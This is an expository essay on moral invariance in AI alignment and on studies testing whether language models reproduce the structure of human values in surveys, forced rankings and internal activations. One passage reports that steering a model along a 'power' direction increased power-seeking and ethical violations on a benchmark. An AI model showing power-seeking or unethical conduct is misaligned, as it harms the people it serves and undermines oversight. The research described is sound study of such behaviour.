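A commenter pointed the author to Timothy Nguyen's critique of a gauge theory of economics. In the author's summary, Nguyen objects that the mathematics is correct but trivial, because economists could make the same points without it. He also objects that the results depend on an arbitrary choice of connecting field. The author replies to the first objection that current rewards probably aren't invariant, since respectable moral frameworks disagree and current training averages over their disagreements. That would make invariance a new requirement, but it doesn't show that gauge theory helps developers meet it. The second objection matters here because developers who can choose the conversion rates freely can make almost any two scores match. For example, a lie that scores 6 and a theft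 that scores 30 become equally bad at a rate of 5.

The author agrees with the second objection but sees the difficulty as useful. If developers can't find a suitable invariant for a reward, they should expect the reward to fail in new situations and discard it. This could leave them with no reward. The author suggests implementing the proposal with a training penalty for moral evaluations that change with the framework. However, a reward that gives every answer the same score would never incur this penalty, and an AI could learn nothing from it. Training would also have to reward getting some verdicts right, and somebody would have to supply them.

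### The same case in different words

*Alignment from equivariance* is mainly about redescribing a case. A program is *equivariant* if a certain change to its input always produces a corresponding change in its output:

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

For example, if a program outlines a truck in a photograph and someone shifts the photograph ten pixels to the left, the outline should also move ten pixels to the left. Similarly, if a user asks a model what to do about a colleague who has embezzled money, changing the colleague's name in the question should give the same result as asking the original question and then changing the name in the answer. When the two routes give the same result, mathematicians say that their diagram *commutes*. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change, as when the model answers "report this person to the police" whatever the name is.

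Even a victim's name may sometimes matter. According to the essay, one might ask different questions after a random assault on Ahmed than after one on Colin, though the same law should apply if their situations turn out to be identical.

Equivariance could also let a model learn more from each piece of human feedback. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small filter at every position, so they don't have to learn separately what a truck looks like in each part of an image. The author cites a case in which an equivariant network needed only a tenth of the usual data, and hopes that one thumbs-down could teach a language model about every case that differs only in irrelevant ways. But the author doesn't know how to build a network that is equivariant to a moral principle. The author also hopes that methods for combining rotations and shifts could help when principles conflict. However,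 a network can be equivariant to rotations and shifts at the same time, while conflicting principles can require incompatible actions, such as telling the grandmother about the cousin's lost job and keeping it from her.

A sequel, *Alignment from equivariance II*, responds to critics who pointed out that a small change of wording can completely change how a model represents a sentence internally. It suggests asking a model "Should I do X?" in English, having it translate the question into German, and checking whether it gives the same answer to both. This tests meaning without requiring anyone to understand the model's internal representations. But a model that always answers yes would pass, and so might one that mistranslates the question.

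Most tests of how well models handle redescription assume that moral conclusions should depend on the morally relevant features of a situation and not on incidental wording. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three fairly small models three versions of each scenario within a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. They converted the answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions between pairs of answers. The contradiction rate reached 78 per cent. However, each scenario gave only three pairs per model. The versions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some changes of verdict may have been justified.

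Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had better results with eight larger models. They asked the models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then asked again after adding unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat histories. The number of features often changed, but their content changed much less. The similarity between the original and new lists averaged 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A model could notice the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently, so this result is compatible with the finding by Libert and colleagues that rewording can drastically change what a model does. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model that gave the same generic list for every case would seem perfectly invariant.

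It isn't always clear whether two descriptions are of the same case. According to *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), models rate the same act as more or less wrong depending on the user's role, and some of this variation may be acceptable because people's duties also depend on their roles. For example, a surgeon and a passer-by who ask whether to cut someone open are in different moral situations. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter before testing for invariance, and *Alignment from equivariance II* leaves this decision to the people in charge of the AI.

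### How invariants disappear

When more changes are allowed, fewer things stay the same. The logician Alfred Tarski explained this through geometry in a 1966 lecture, published as *What are Logical Notions?* (1986). If we may only move a triangle, the lengths of its sides stay the same. If we may also enlarge it, only its angles and the ratios between its sides stay the same. If we may stretch it in one direction as well, we can turn any triangle into any other. If we may swap any points in space, even straight lines need not stay straight, and little stays the same except facts about number, such as how many points there are.

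Moral verdicts change in much the same way. Suppose the Harts and the Moyas both permit saving a drowning child and forbid torture for fun. The Harts permit telling the grandmother the truth and forbid covering for the cousin, while the Moyas do the reverse. Each row of the table adds a kind of change to those above it.

| Changes allowed | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Rewording the case | All four of a family's verdicts |
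| Switching between the families | Saving is permitted, torture is forbidden, and telling and covering get opposite verdicts |
| Swapping "permitted" and "forbidden" | Saving and torture get opposite verdicts, and so do telling and covering |
| Exchanging any acts | Two acts get one verdict and the other two get the opposite one |

No verdict is invariant in the third row, because swapping "permitted" and "forbidden" changes every verdict. One could reasonably exclude this swap because nobody holds such an inverted morality, but recognising it as inverted requires already knowing that saving a child is permitted. Tarski notes that if we fix four suitably placed points in space, the only transformation left is the one that moves nothing. Fixing the verdict on saving the child similarly excludes the swap.

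If the acts stay fixed, a verdict is invariant only when it follows from every moral system under consideration. The invariant verdicts are therefore shared content again. In the second row, they are the verdicts on saving and torture. An AI that followed them would still have a content target, but one containing few verdicts.

In *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, Waldner (2025) reaches a similar result using a "moral problem space", an abstract space that represents every moral distinction an AI might need. Waldner uses it to turn theories about the nature of morality into hypotheses that researchers can test. For instance, if moral facts exist independently of what people think, directions for concepts such as fairness and harm might appear consistently inside models with different designs, and adjusting them should change the models' behaviour in predictable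 ways. But models learn from much of the same text, so these directions could reflect common human opinions rather than independent moral facts.

If morality instead depends on culture, Waldner suggests looking for a "human moral kernel":

M^H = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ C_K

Here C_j is the set of values that culture j holds, so the kernel contains only the values that all K cultures share. Adding another culture can shrink the kernel but never enlarge it. Waldner wants to use the kernel to decide whom an AI should treat as part of its own group, and warns that the wrong definition could include elephants, which also mourn their dead, or leave out some humans.

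### Burning the dead and eating them

Invariants can include more than the judgements that moral systems share if a mapping changes the acts along with the moral system. The Greek historian Herodotus (trans. A. D. Godley, 1920) tells how Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks what price they would accept to eat their fathers' dead bodies. They said they wouldn't do it for any price. Darius then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what would make them willing to burn their dead fathers, as the Greeks did. They cried out that he shouldn't speak of so horrid an act.

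If we compare the two peoples act by act, they disagree about both burning and eating. But suppose that a mapping f pairs Greek burning with Callatian eating, and Greek eating with Callatian burning. If v_G and v_C are the two peoples' verdicts, then

v_C(f(a)) = v_G(a)

for both acts. Each people requires its own rite and rejects the other's, and the invariant is that people should honour their dead in the way their own people do. This is much more useful than an empty list of agreements. An assistant could use it to help a Greek and a Callatian plan their fathers' funerals, and to explain to each that the other means no disrespect.

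The verdicts alone don't justify this pairing, because the equation would also hold if burning the dead were paired with an unrelated Callatian duty, such as feeding guests. A better reason is that both rites are ways children treat their dead parents. But calling both rites ways of honouring the dead assumes that the two peoples have the same motive, and Herodotus doesn't explain why the Callatiae ate their parents. If they did it to honour them, the mapping rests on a value that the Greeks share. If they did it for another reason, the mapping may be wrong.

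In the story, Darius, not the Greeks or the Callatiae, chooses the comparison, asks the questions and provides the interpreters. Herodotus thinks that if all nations could choose among all customs, each would prefer its own. A Greek could therefore understand what eating the dead means to the Callatiae and still consider it a desecration. To use the mapping as a guide to conduct, an AI would have to treat the difference between the rites as morally unimportant, and the Greeks deny that it is.

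Other mappings show more clearly why this choice matters. Suppose one town stones adulterers and another lets the wronged spouse divorce. Both practices respond to adultery and may be meant to protect marriage, so a mapping could pair them and treat stoning as the first town's version of divorce. To reject this mapping, one has to point out what stoning does to a person, which appeals to the content of morality rather than its structure.

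The mapping also fails when members of both peoples must hold one funeral together. Suppose a man dies and leaves two sons, one raised among the Greeks and the other among the Callatiae. An assistant could explain that both sons want to honour their father, which might make them less angry with each other. But there is only one body, and each son considers the other's rite an outrage. They could follow their father's wishes or the custom of the place, or agree to bury him instead. None of these follows from the mapping, and if both sons accepted one, they would have found a shared value.

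### Letting moral views change

Even a good set of invariants could become outdated. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any static encoding of values will fit poorly with situations that AI creates. For example, once millions of people write with AI, they face the new question of whether honesty requires them to disclose that a machine wrote the text.

One response is to let moral views change and fix only the conditions under which people can revise them. An AI's constitution could require it to keep important decisions reversible, record the reasons for moral changes and prevent any person or machine from dominating the rest. It could also protect basic rights, leave room for unpopular ways of life and forbid the AI to manipulate people's moral thinking. Within these limits, the AI would divide its confidence among many moral theories and change it no more than new evidence or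 arguments require. Mathematically, if q is the old set of probabilities, the AI would choose the new set p that fits what people have learned and minimises

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and people find a decisive reason to reject the third. The other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375, which keeps their ratio the same. But a theory whose probability falls to zero can never recover under this rule, so the AI should almost never rule one out completely.

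These constitutional invariants hold over time, even if people change their minds about almost everything else, but they are still values that not everyone shares. Someone who believes that God has revealed a final moral law has little reason to protect other people's freedom to revise it. The formula also doesn't define moral evidence, so somebody has to decide whether a sermon, a survey or an animal's suffering should change the probabilities. Still, people with very different moral views could probably accept a short list of such protections more easily than a complete moral code. The approach is best understood as a small content target, since it leaves most other moral questions open.

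### From what people share to what an AI should do

Even if researchers found a relation that held in every moral system, it would not follow that an AI ought to act on it. This is an instance of Hume's Law, which holds that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. *Moral gauge theory* discusses this objection and accepts that we can't know which symmetries are correct.

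The philosopher Gillian Russell proved a precise version of Hume's Law in *How to prove Hume's Law* (2021) and developed it in the book *Barriers to Entailment*. Pigden (2025) explains in a review of the book that the proof uses a logic in which people ought to do something if they do it in every ideal world. A statement is descriptive if its truth doesn't depend on which worlds count as ideal. True descriptive premises therefore stay true when we change which worlds are ideal. If that change can make a conclusion false, the premises don't entail it. For example, "every known society approves of helping one's family" stays true whichever worlds are ideal, but "an AI ought to help people's families" may not.

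The theorem needs an exception. In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior pointed out that if the English commonly drink tea, then either they commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot. The conclusion contains an "ought", but given the premise it stays true whichever worlds are ideal, so it doesn't imply that anyone ought to be shot.

Pigden stresses that the theorem doesn't rule out moral truths. A similar theorem shows that we can't deduce the future from the past, yet there are truths about the future. The comparison also suggests that invariants, the verdicts that very different moralities share, might be evidence of what is right, just as past sunrises are evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow without entailing it. But this requires a reason to think that people's moral views tend to be correct. If people agree only because the same prejudice helped all their societies to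 survive, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

A content target already contains an "ought", although its supporters still need a moral argument for choosing it. A developer with a relational target has to add an "ought", such as the principle that an AI should respect every people's way of honouring its dead. The Greeks and the Callatiae might both reject that principle.

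## Whether language models' survey answers hang together as people's do

An AI can follow a relational target only if it represents how people's values relate to one another. Researchers can test this by giving a language model a questionnaire that people have already answered. Most compare the model's answers with people's one question at a time, which does not test how the answers relate to one another.

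### The right totals from the wrong people

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with questions about life satisfaction and happiness. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say they are satisfied and 60 say they are happy. The table compares these people with two imaginary models that reproduce both totals.

| | People | Model with unrelated answers | Model with identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
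| Satisfied and happy | 54 | 36 | 60 |
| Only satisfied | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Only happy | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Neither | 34 | 16 | 40 |
| Correlation | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The two totals are consistent with 20 to 60 people being both satisfied and happy, so the correlation could be anywhere from −0.67 to 1. Real models make both kinds of mistake, and neither shows up in the marginal distributions.

A model's average answers can resemble people's even when they don't depend on the questions. Andersen and Dichas gave the Norwegian moral foundations questionnaire to six openly available models. Three failed a check based on two control questions that attentive people answer predictably. The study also found flat, middling answers, some of which still looked close to the human averages.

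### What stands in for a population

A correlation requires many respondents who differ from one another, but a language model is a single program. Andersen and Dichas asked the model each question in a new conversation, so nothing connected its answers. They created artificial respondents by drawing random answers from the model's probabilities, but the correlations between questions shrank towards zero. They therefore could not test whether a model reproduces the two clusters in the Norwegian answers.

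To get around this, researchers have to vary something. They have asked a model to imitate different groups, repeated a questionnaire in separate conversations, compared different models, changed the language, or given a model profiles of real people. What they vary determines what a correlation means. If the respondents are 21 different models, a correlation between loyalty and authority shows that models that rate disloyalty as more wrong also tend to rate disobedience as more wrong. It doesn't show that any of those models would predict that the two concerns go together in people.

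### Ten imitated groups

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared two ways of making Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024, imitate ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. In *persona prompting*, the researchers instruct the model to answer as a member of the group. The other method uses OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. Each version answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

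Fine-tuning came closer to the human marginals for eight of the ten groups, but the average distance was only slightly smaller, about 0.20 compared with 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers analyzed the correlation structure using the 175 questions with ordered answers.

| | Correlation with the human table | Typical error per pair of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 |
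| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages, shuffled among the groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Both methods captured very little of the human pattern. Persona prompting was slightly better at showing which pairs of questions go together, but fine-tuning had the smaller error. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, persona prompting was better on both measures, with a correlation of 0.240 compared with −0.018 for fine-tuning.

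The ceiling of 0.999 makes the human table look more certain than it is. Both halves of the sample contain the same ten groups, so the figure shows that each group's averages are stable. Ten other groups might have produced a different table. With ten groups, two unrelated questions typically have a correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative, by chance.

The human correlations are also unusually strong. Their typical size, calculated from the error for the shuffled averages, is √(0.849² − 0.33²), or about 0.78. These are correlations between group averages, so a few large contrasts, perhaps between the Middle East and the other groups, could produce them even if individuals' opinions are only weakly related.

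Phi-3-mini also answered survey questions poorly. Reversing the order of the answer options moved its average answer by about a fifth of the scale, so the researchers averaged over both orders. With persona prompting, it gave the same answer all 500 times to between 6 and 17 questions per group. The study shows that a method can better match the distribution of people's answers to each question without better matching how their answers to different questions relate, but the very low correlations it found may not apply to stronger models.

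Some small models hardly respond to personas. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave models the newer moral foundations questionnaire with 19 country personas, 50 times for each country. A small Mistral model's answers differed significantly between countries on only 2 of the 36 questions, so correlations across its personas would be mostly noise. A small Qwen model distinguished the countries on 34 questions, and its averages were closer to people's than those of a version ten times larger.

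### One model in many conversations

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, treated each conversation as a respondent. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, answered 143 World Values Survey questions within a single conversation, and Libovický repeated this many times. The correlations across conversations could then be set beside those across people in a given country, using a version of the Frobenius distance. (The distances must be on a reduced scale, since the ones on the diagonal alone would give an ordinary table of 143 questions a norm of about 12.)

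The distances between countries' correlation tables ranged from 0.64 for China and Iran to 0.95 for the United States and Iran. Of the models, Mistral had the average answers closest to Americans' when it explained its reasoning before each answer. The average squared difference was 0.022, about as small as the differences between Western countries. But Mistral's correlation table was 1.62 from the American one, much further than any country's. LLaMA 3's average answers were further from Americans', at 0.059, though its correlation table was closer, at 1.29.

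Mistral's correlations were too strong overall. The norm of its correlation table was 2.80, compared with about 1.66 for people. Chance may account for part of this, because Libovický recommends only dozens of conversations per model. With 50 conversations, chance typically shifts a correlation by 0.14, but in the national samples it shifts one by only 0.02 to 0.03. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since LLaMA 3's norm was only 0.90 when it gave scores without reasoning.

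A bigger problem is that the conversations don't represent different people. They start from the same instructions and diverge only because the model picks some of its words at random. An early answer in favour of religion remains in the conversation and may influence later answers about the family. Libovický defends the comparison by arguing that a language model contains many possible speakers and each conversation brings out one of them. If that is wrong, the strong correlations show mainly that the model stays consistent with its earlier answers.

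### Different models as respondents

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models from six companies. Each model rated how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis then checked whether models that judged violations of one moral foundation harshly did the same for another.

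Loyalty, authority and purity formed the binding cluster, with the strongest correlations. But care and fairness were not strongly correlated, and care instead went with purity and authority. Kirgis suggests this is because companies train all their models to avoid anything toxic, whatever other values the models express. The content of the scenes may also be a reason. Kirgis's example for fairness is a student copying a classmate's answers, which is a matter of proportionality, and proportionality went with the binding foundations in Atari and colleagues' American sample too. The weak correlation between care and fairness may therefore be due more to what "fairness" covers than to a difference between models and people. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern inside the models, with fairness closer to authority than to care in 12 of 14.

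Twenty-one respondents is a small sample, and its effective size is even smaller because models from the same company resemble each other. Also, a model without the two clusters might differ from Norwegians but still resemble people elsewhere.

### Languages in place of countries

Models can also distort the relations between whole populations. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini the World Values Survey's questions about how far 13 actions, such as divorce and cheating on taxes, can be justified. They asked each question ten times in every language that interviewers had used for the survey or its European counterpart. They scored each country by taking a weighted average of the answers in its languages, with English counting for 77 per cent of Canada's score and French for 23 per cent. They measured the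 moral distance between two countries as the typical gap between their scores across the 13 actions.

In the model's answers, Western countries were closer to the rest of the world than they are in the surveys. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language. This changed the pattern of distances, because the largest division in the surveys became less pronounced while smaller ones did not. If all distances had shrunk in proportion, representational similarity analysis would have given a perfect score, because the pattern would have stayed the same.

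The compression came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's scores varied much less between countries than people's do. The model's scores varied more than people's on political violence. Vicario and colleagues' text is inconsistent about the sign of some differences, so it is unclear whether the model was stricter or more lenient than people on certain topics, but this doesn't affect the distances.

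Part of the result follows from the method. The prompts for Argentina, Chile and Mexico were all only in Spanish, so the distance between the model's scores for them is zero, however much people in the three countries disagree. GPT-4o-mini is also an older model, and language alone may be a weak clue to a country. Chae and colleagues found that prompts that name the country can exaggerate differences instead. An assistant that guessed a user's morality from the language of the conversation would have particular trouble with Spanish, Arabic and English.

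### Newer models make people too consistent

Studies from the second half of 2026 use stronger models and give them the profiles of real individuals, which is closer to what an assistant does when it knows a few facts about a user. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees that listed details such as age, education and role. The models answered a 68-item questionnaire that covers engagement, performance and attitudes to change at work rather than moral values.

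The best model's correlation table correlated with the human one at 0.81. The same 100 people's real answers gave a correlation of 0.92, but that figure is inflated because those people were among the 263 used as the standard. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė held out 53 people and compared them with the rest, the correlation was 0.76. The best models therefore reproduced the pattern of correlations about as well as a small new sample of people would.

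This is far better than Phi-3-mini's 0.158, though the test was easier. The 68 items belong to 12 short scales, and the wording often shows which items measure the same thing. A *Gaussian copula*, a statistical method that imitates the distribution of answers to each item and the correlations between items in a real sample, also reached 0.81 when the researchers fitted it to the other 163 employees. It uses no language model, but unlike the models, it learned from real answers to the same questions.

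The newer models mostly get the strength of the correlations wrong. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which uses the same questionnaire, the average correlation between two items was 0.36 for a typical generative model and 0.25 for the 100 people it imitated. The models' average correlation was too high in 42 of 47 cases. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that in the models' answers, 67 per cent of pairs of scales were too closely correlated to count as distinct, compared with 33 per cent in people's. They suspect that a model turns a profile into a simple character, such as a hardworking employee, and answers every question as that character would.

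The same thing happens with political opinions. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, used three American surveys and three models (Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol). They gave each model people's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation.

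These two results are connected. Qwen and Gemma gave a separate set of probabilities for each question, so only the profile could link one answer to another. If party is the only link between two answers, their correlation is

r₁₂ = r₁ₚ × r₂ₚ

where r₁ₚ and r₂ₚ are each answer's correlation with party. When party explains 10 per cent of the variation in both answers, they correlate at √0.1 × √0.1 = 0.1. When it explains 40 per cent, they correlate at 0.4. A model that exaggerates the importance of party therefore makes all political opinions hang together too tightly. It turns most people into the ideologues whom Baldassarri and Goldberg found in only part of the American electorate.

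GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest figures, but Bang and colleagues tested it this way on only one survey, and it answered all the questions at once, so its earlier answers could influence later ones. Party is the main dividing line in all three surveys, so the results might differ in a country with many parties or on questions about private life.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that language models' answers match what a person's characteristics predict more closely than the person's own answers do. The study predicted each person's attitude from his or her characteristics, then compared that prediction with the answers. People's own answers correlated with the prediction at 0.44, while Gemini's correlated at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55. But the models' answers correlated with those of the individuals they were imitating at only 0.28 and 0.26. An assistant that reasoned this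 way would treat a user as more typical of her group than she is. It could still explain correctly that honesty and loyalty conflict, since these surveys include no questions about which values a choice would sacrifice.

### Correcting the relations

Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to one of the surveys until the totals for every question matched those among people. Correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.5 to 2.4 times too strong.

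Adding randomness appears to help, but only because it pulls every correlation towards zero, and it also makes the simulated people change their answers too often. When real respondents answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides on an issue in 8.1 per cent of cases. With Qwen, the usual remedies, such as more random sampling or an instruction to avoid the party line, made the correlations roughly right but raised this rate to between 14.9 and 18.1 per cent.

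Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party: a level of interest in politics, the importance they place on six of Schwartz's values, and departures from the party line on particular issues. They also made the answers less random. On Qwen, correlations between unrelated issues fell to 1.1 times the human level, and simulated people changed sides in 7.4 per cent of cases. The correlation error was still 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. On GPT-6.1-Sol, the method did better than the alternatives when the researchers matched only the overall totals, but worse when they also matched the totals within each party.

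The values themselves contributed little. Removing them made the correlations worse on Qwen and better on Gemma. Bang and colleagues had drawn the importance of each value independently, so a simulated person who valued tradition was no less likely to value self-direction. This left out the relations that Schwartz's theory describes, and the experiment doesn't show whether including them would have helped.

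Training on complete questionnaires is more promising, because the model can learn the relations from real people. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with the European Social Survey, a model trained on questions one at a time gave answers that were too loosely related, the opposite of the problem with Bang's models. Their combined method corrected most of this with only 1,000 training questionnaires. Its average error in Cronbach's alpha was 0.07, compared with 0.41 for single-question training. It also worked when both the values and the countries were absent from training, with an error of 0.08 compared with 0.38. But alpha measures whether answers about the same value agree. A model could get it right for both tradition and stimulation without learning that people who prize one tend to care less about the other.

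## Value structure in forced rankings and inside language models

Some respondents agree with almost everything in a questionnaire, which can make unrelated values seem related. A forced ranking avoids this because putting one statement higher means putting another lower. Zheng and colleagues had 35 people and 12 language models rank the same 140 moral statements, then compared the results using Procrustes alignment and representational similarity analysis.

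### Sorting 140 moral statements

The participants judged how far each statement deserved priority as a general moral principle, and placed it in one of nine columns numbered from −4 to +4. The column sizes were fixed, with 8 statements in each end column, then 12, 16 and 20 towards the centre, and 28 in the middle. The models ranked the statements from 1 to 140, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model picks its words), which gave 240 sorts.

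Zheng and colleagues used factor analysis to group people who sorted the statements alike, whereas it is usually used to group questions that people answer alike. They found three viewpoints, represented by 22, 8 and 5 people, and named them Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. They worked out a typical sort for each viewpoint, so every statement has three coordinates, one for its column in each typical sort.

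| Statement, in brief | Empathic Protection | Civic Decency | Liberty & Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| We should protect people from physical harm, even at a personal cost | −2 | −4 | 3 |
| People who ignore suffering they could easily relieve deserve harsh judgment | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| People should be free to choose their own way of life | 1 | 4 | −1 |

On this three-dimensional map, the first two statements are 1 unit apart, while the first and third are √(3² + 8² + 4²) ≈ 9.4 units apart.

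The names seem to be attached to the wrong viewpoints. "Liberty & Accountability" gives top priority to helping vulnerable people and puts a statement against government control of information in the bottom column. "Civic Decency" gives top priority to the freedom to choose one's partner, career and beliefs. The scores don't depend on the names.

The fixed column sizes create a more serious problem. Most people would accept nearly all of the 140 statements, but the instructions described column −3 as "clearly wrong" and −4 as "extremely unacceptable". Someone who agreed with every statement still had to put 20 of them in those two columns. In the most common viewpoint, the bottom column includes the statement that a society is failing morally if it tolerates widespread hunger and homelessness, probably because the higher columns were already full. The sorts are therefore better evidence of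 what people prioritize than of what they reject.

The map is also a poor test of Schwartz's circle because the statements cover the circle unevenly. Sixty-nine lie between openness to change and self-transcendence, and only one lies between openness and self-enhancement. The 35 participants lived in 22 countries, but the researchers recruited them through personal networks, and 31 were under 35 years old. Leaving out any one person hardly changed the viewpoints, but a different group might have produced quite different ones.

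### Low scores, and no clear progress

The table shows the results at temperature 0. The first column of figures is the average correlation between a model's own ten sorts.

| Model | Agreement with itself | Procrustes score | Correlation of distance tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.546 | 0.277 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.237 | 0.122 |
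| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.794 | 0.174 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.863 | 0.139 | −0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.759 | 0.047 | −0.012 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.000 | None | None |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | None | None |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | None | None |

Even the best scores are low. Zheng and colleagues give no chance level for comparison, but because Procrustes alignment uses whichever rotation fits best, two random maps of this size would score about 0.12 on average and sometimes as much as 0.18. Ten of the 19 Procrustes scores across both temperatures are below 0.18. The paper also gives no human ceiling, such as the score a second group of people would get, so it is hard to know how far short a score of 0.37 falls.

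Newer models were not reliably closer to people than older ones. At both temperatures, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a higher Procrustes score than GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek-V3 had a higher one than DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Differences between people and differences between runs

The human map reflects lasting disagreements between people, but a model's map does not. To make a model's map, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the sorts differ, to the model's ten sorts. The model received the same instructions each time, so its sorts differ only because of randomness in how it produced its answers.

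Principal component analysis normally subtracts each statement's average position first. A statement that a model always puts in the top column, or always in the bottom one, then has coordinates of zero, so the model's map leaves out its most settled priorities. At temperature 0, two typical sorts by Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by only about four statements moving one column each. Its map can show little more than which statements were near the boundary between two columns.

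Models whose sorts hardly differed received no Procrustes score, because the researchers couldn't extract three dimensions from those sorts. Even a model that perfectly reproduced the most common human viewpoint ten times would get no score. The three models whose sorts were least consistent have the three highest scores. This suggests that the score depends partly on how much a model's sorts vary.

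Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average sort with the three typical human sorts and kept the highest correlation. Across models, the median was 0.143 and the maximum was 0.332. Models with higher correlations tended to have lower Procrustes scores (r = −0.41). The researchers conclude that the maps contain information that average priorities don't. The same result could also arise if the maps mostly reflect random variation between runs.

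The Procrustes step also permits reflections, so a model whose map is the human map inverted would get a perfect score. The researchers could hardly have forbidden reflections here, because the signs of the components are arbitrary. Only the comparison of average sorts tests whether models and people rank the same statements first.

The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal too. When the researchers changed it for GPT-5.1, the model's average rankings before and after correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at the higher temperature. These figures are rough because the researchers used only three sorts per wording, but such a large change in priorities is striking because GPT-5.1 had the highest Procrustes score. A fairer comparison would give a model the profiles of 35 different people and check whether its sorts formed the same three viewpoints.

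### Schwartz's circle inside a model

Instead of asking a model to rank its values, researchers can look at the numbers it computes while writing an answer, called its activations. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found a direction in these activations for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers took 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots, and collected answers from a model with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. Another model judged whether each answer expressed the value. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer:

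v = mean(activations when the value is expressed) − mean(activations when it is not)

Adding a multiple of v while the model writes should make it express the value more. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, this raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by an average of 1.7 points with directions found without instructions and 2.2 points with directions found using instructions. Directions found in English also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. On a separate benchmark, adding the power direction increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while adding the benevolence direction reduced both.

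The researchers then split each value's two directions into a shared axis and an axis of difference. A two-dimensional map of the ten shared axes kept 72.5 per cent of the variation and resembled Schwartz's circle. The four higher-order values matched their predicted places fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. The match for all ten values was looser but better than chance. The axes of difference did not form the circle.

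*Steering Geometry* reports a similar pattern. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a program trained to check which values an action expresses also learned roughly the right circular order. It scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and seemed to confuse achievement with self-direction.

However, a model could contain this circle without having human-like priorities. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) found much the same circle using only text embeddings, which represent the meaning of the questions in a values questionnaire. No model had to answer the questions or make a choice. Randomly generated embeddings produced no meaningful values, so the circle comes from what a model has learned about language. But a model can learn that "power" and "equality" belong to different topics without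 learning how people choose between them.

Flat maps can also exaggerate conflict. Principal component analysis subtracts the average of the ten values' directions, much as centring subtracts a person's average rating. Two values can then lie on opposite sides of the map even if strengthening one in the model also strengthens the other.

### Changing one value and watching the others

A better test of conflict is to strengthen one value and see what happens to its opposite. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) measured which values shift together when researchers steer a model towards a target value. The values with the strongest side effects were next to one another on Schwartz's circle. Steering comes closer to testing the relations among values than mapping their directions does, although neighbouring values could also shift together because their meanings overlap.

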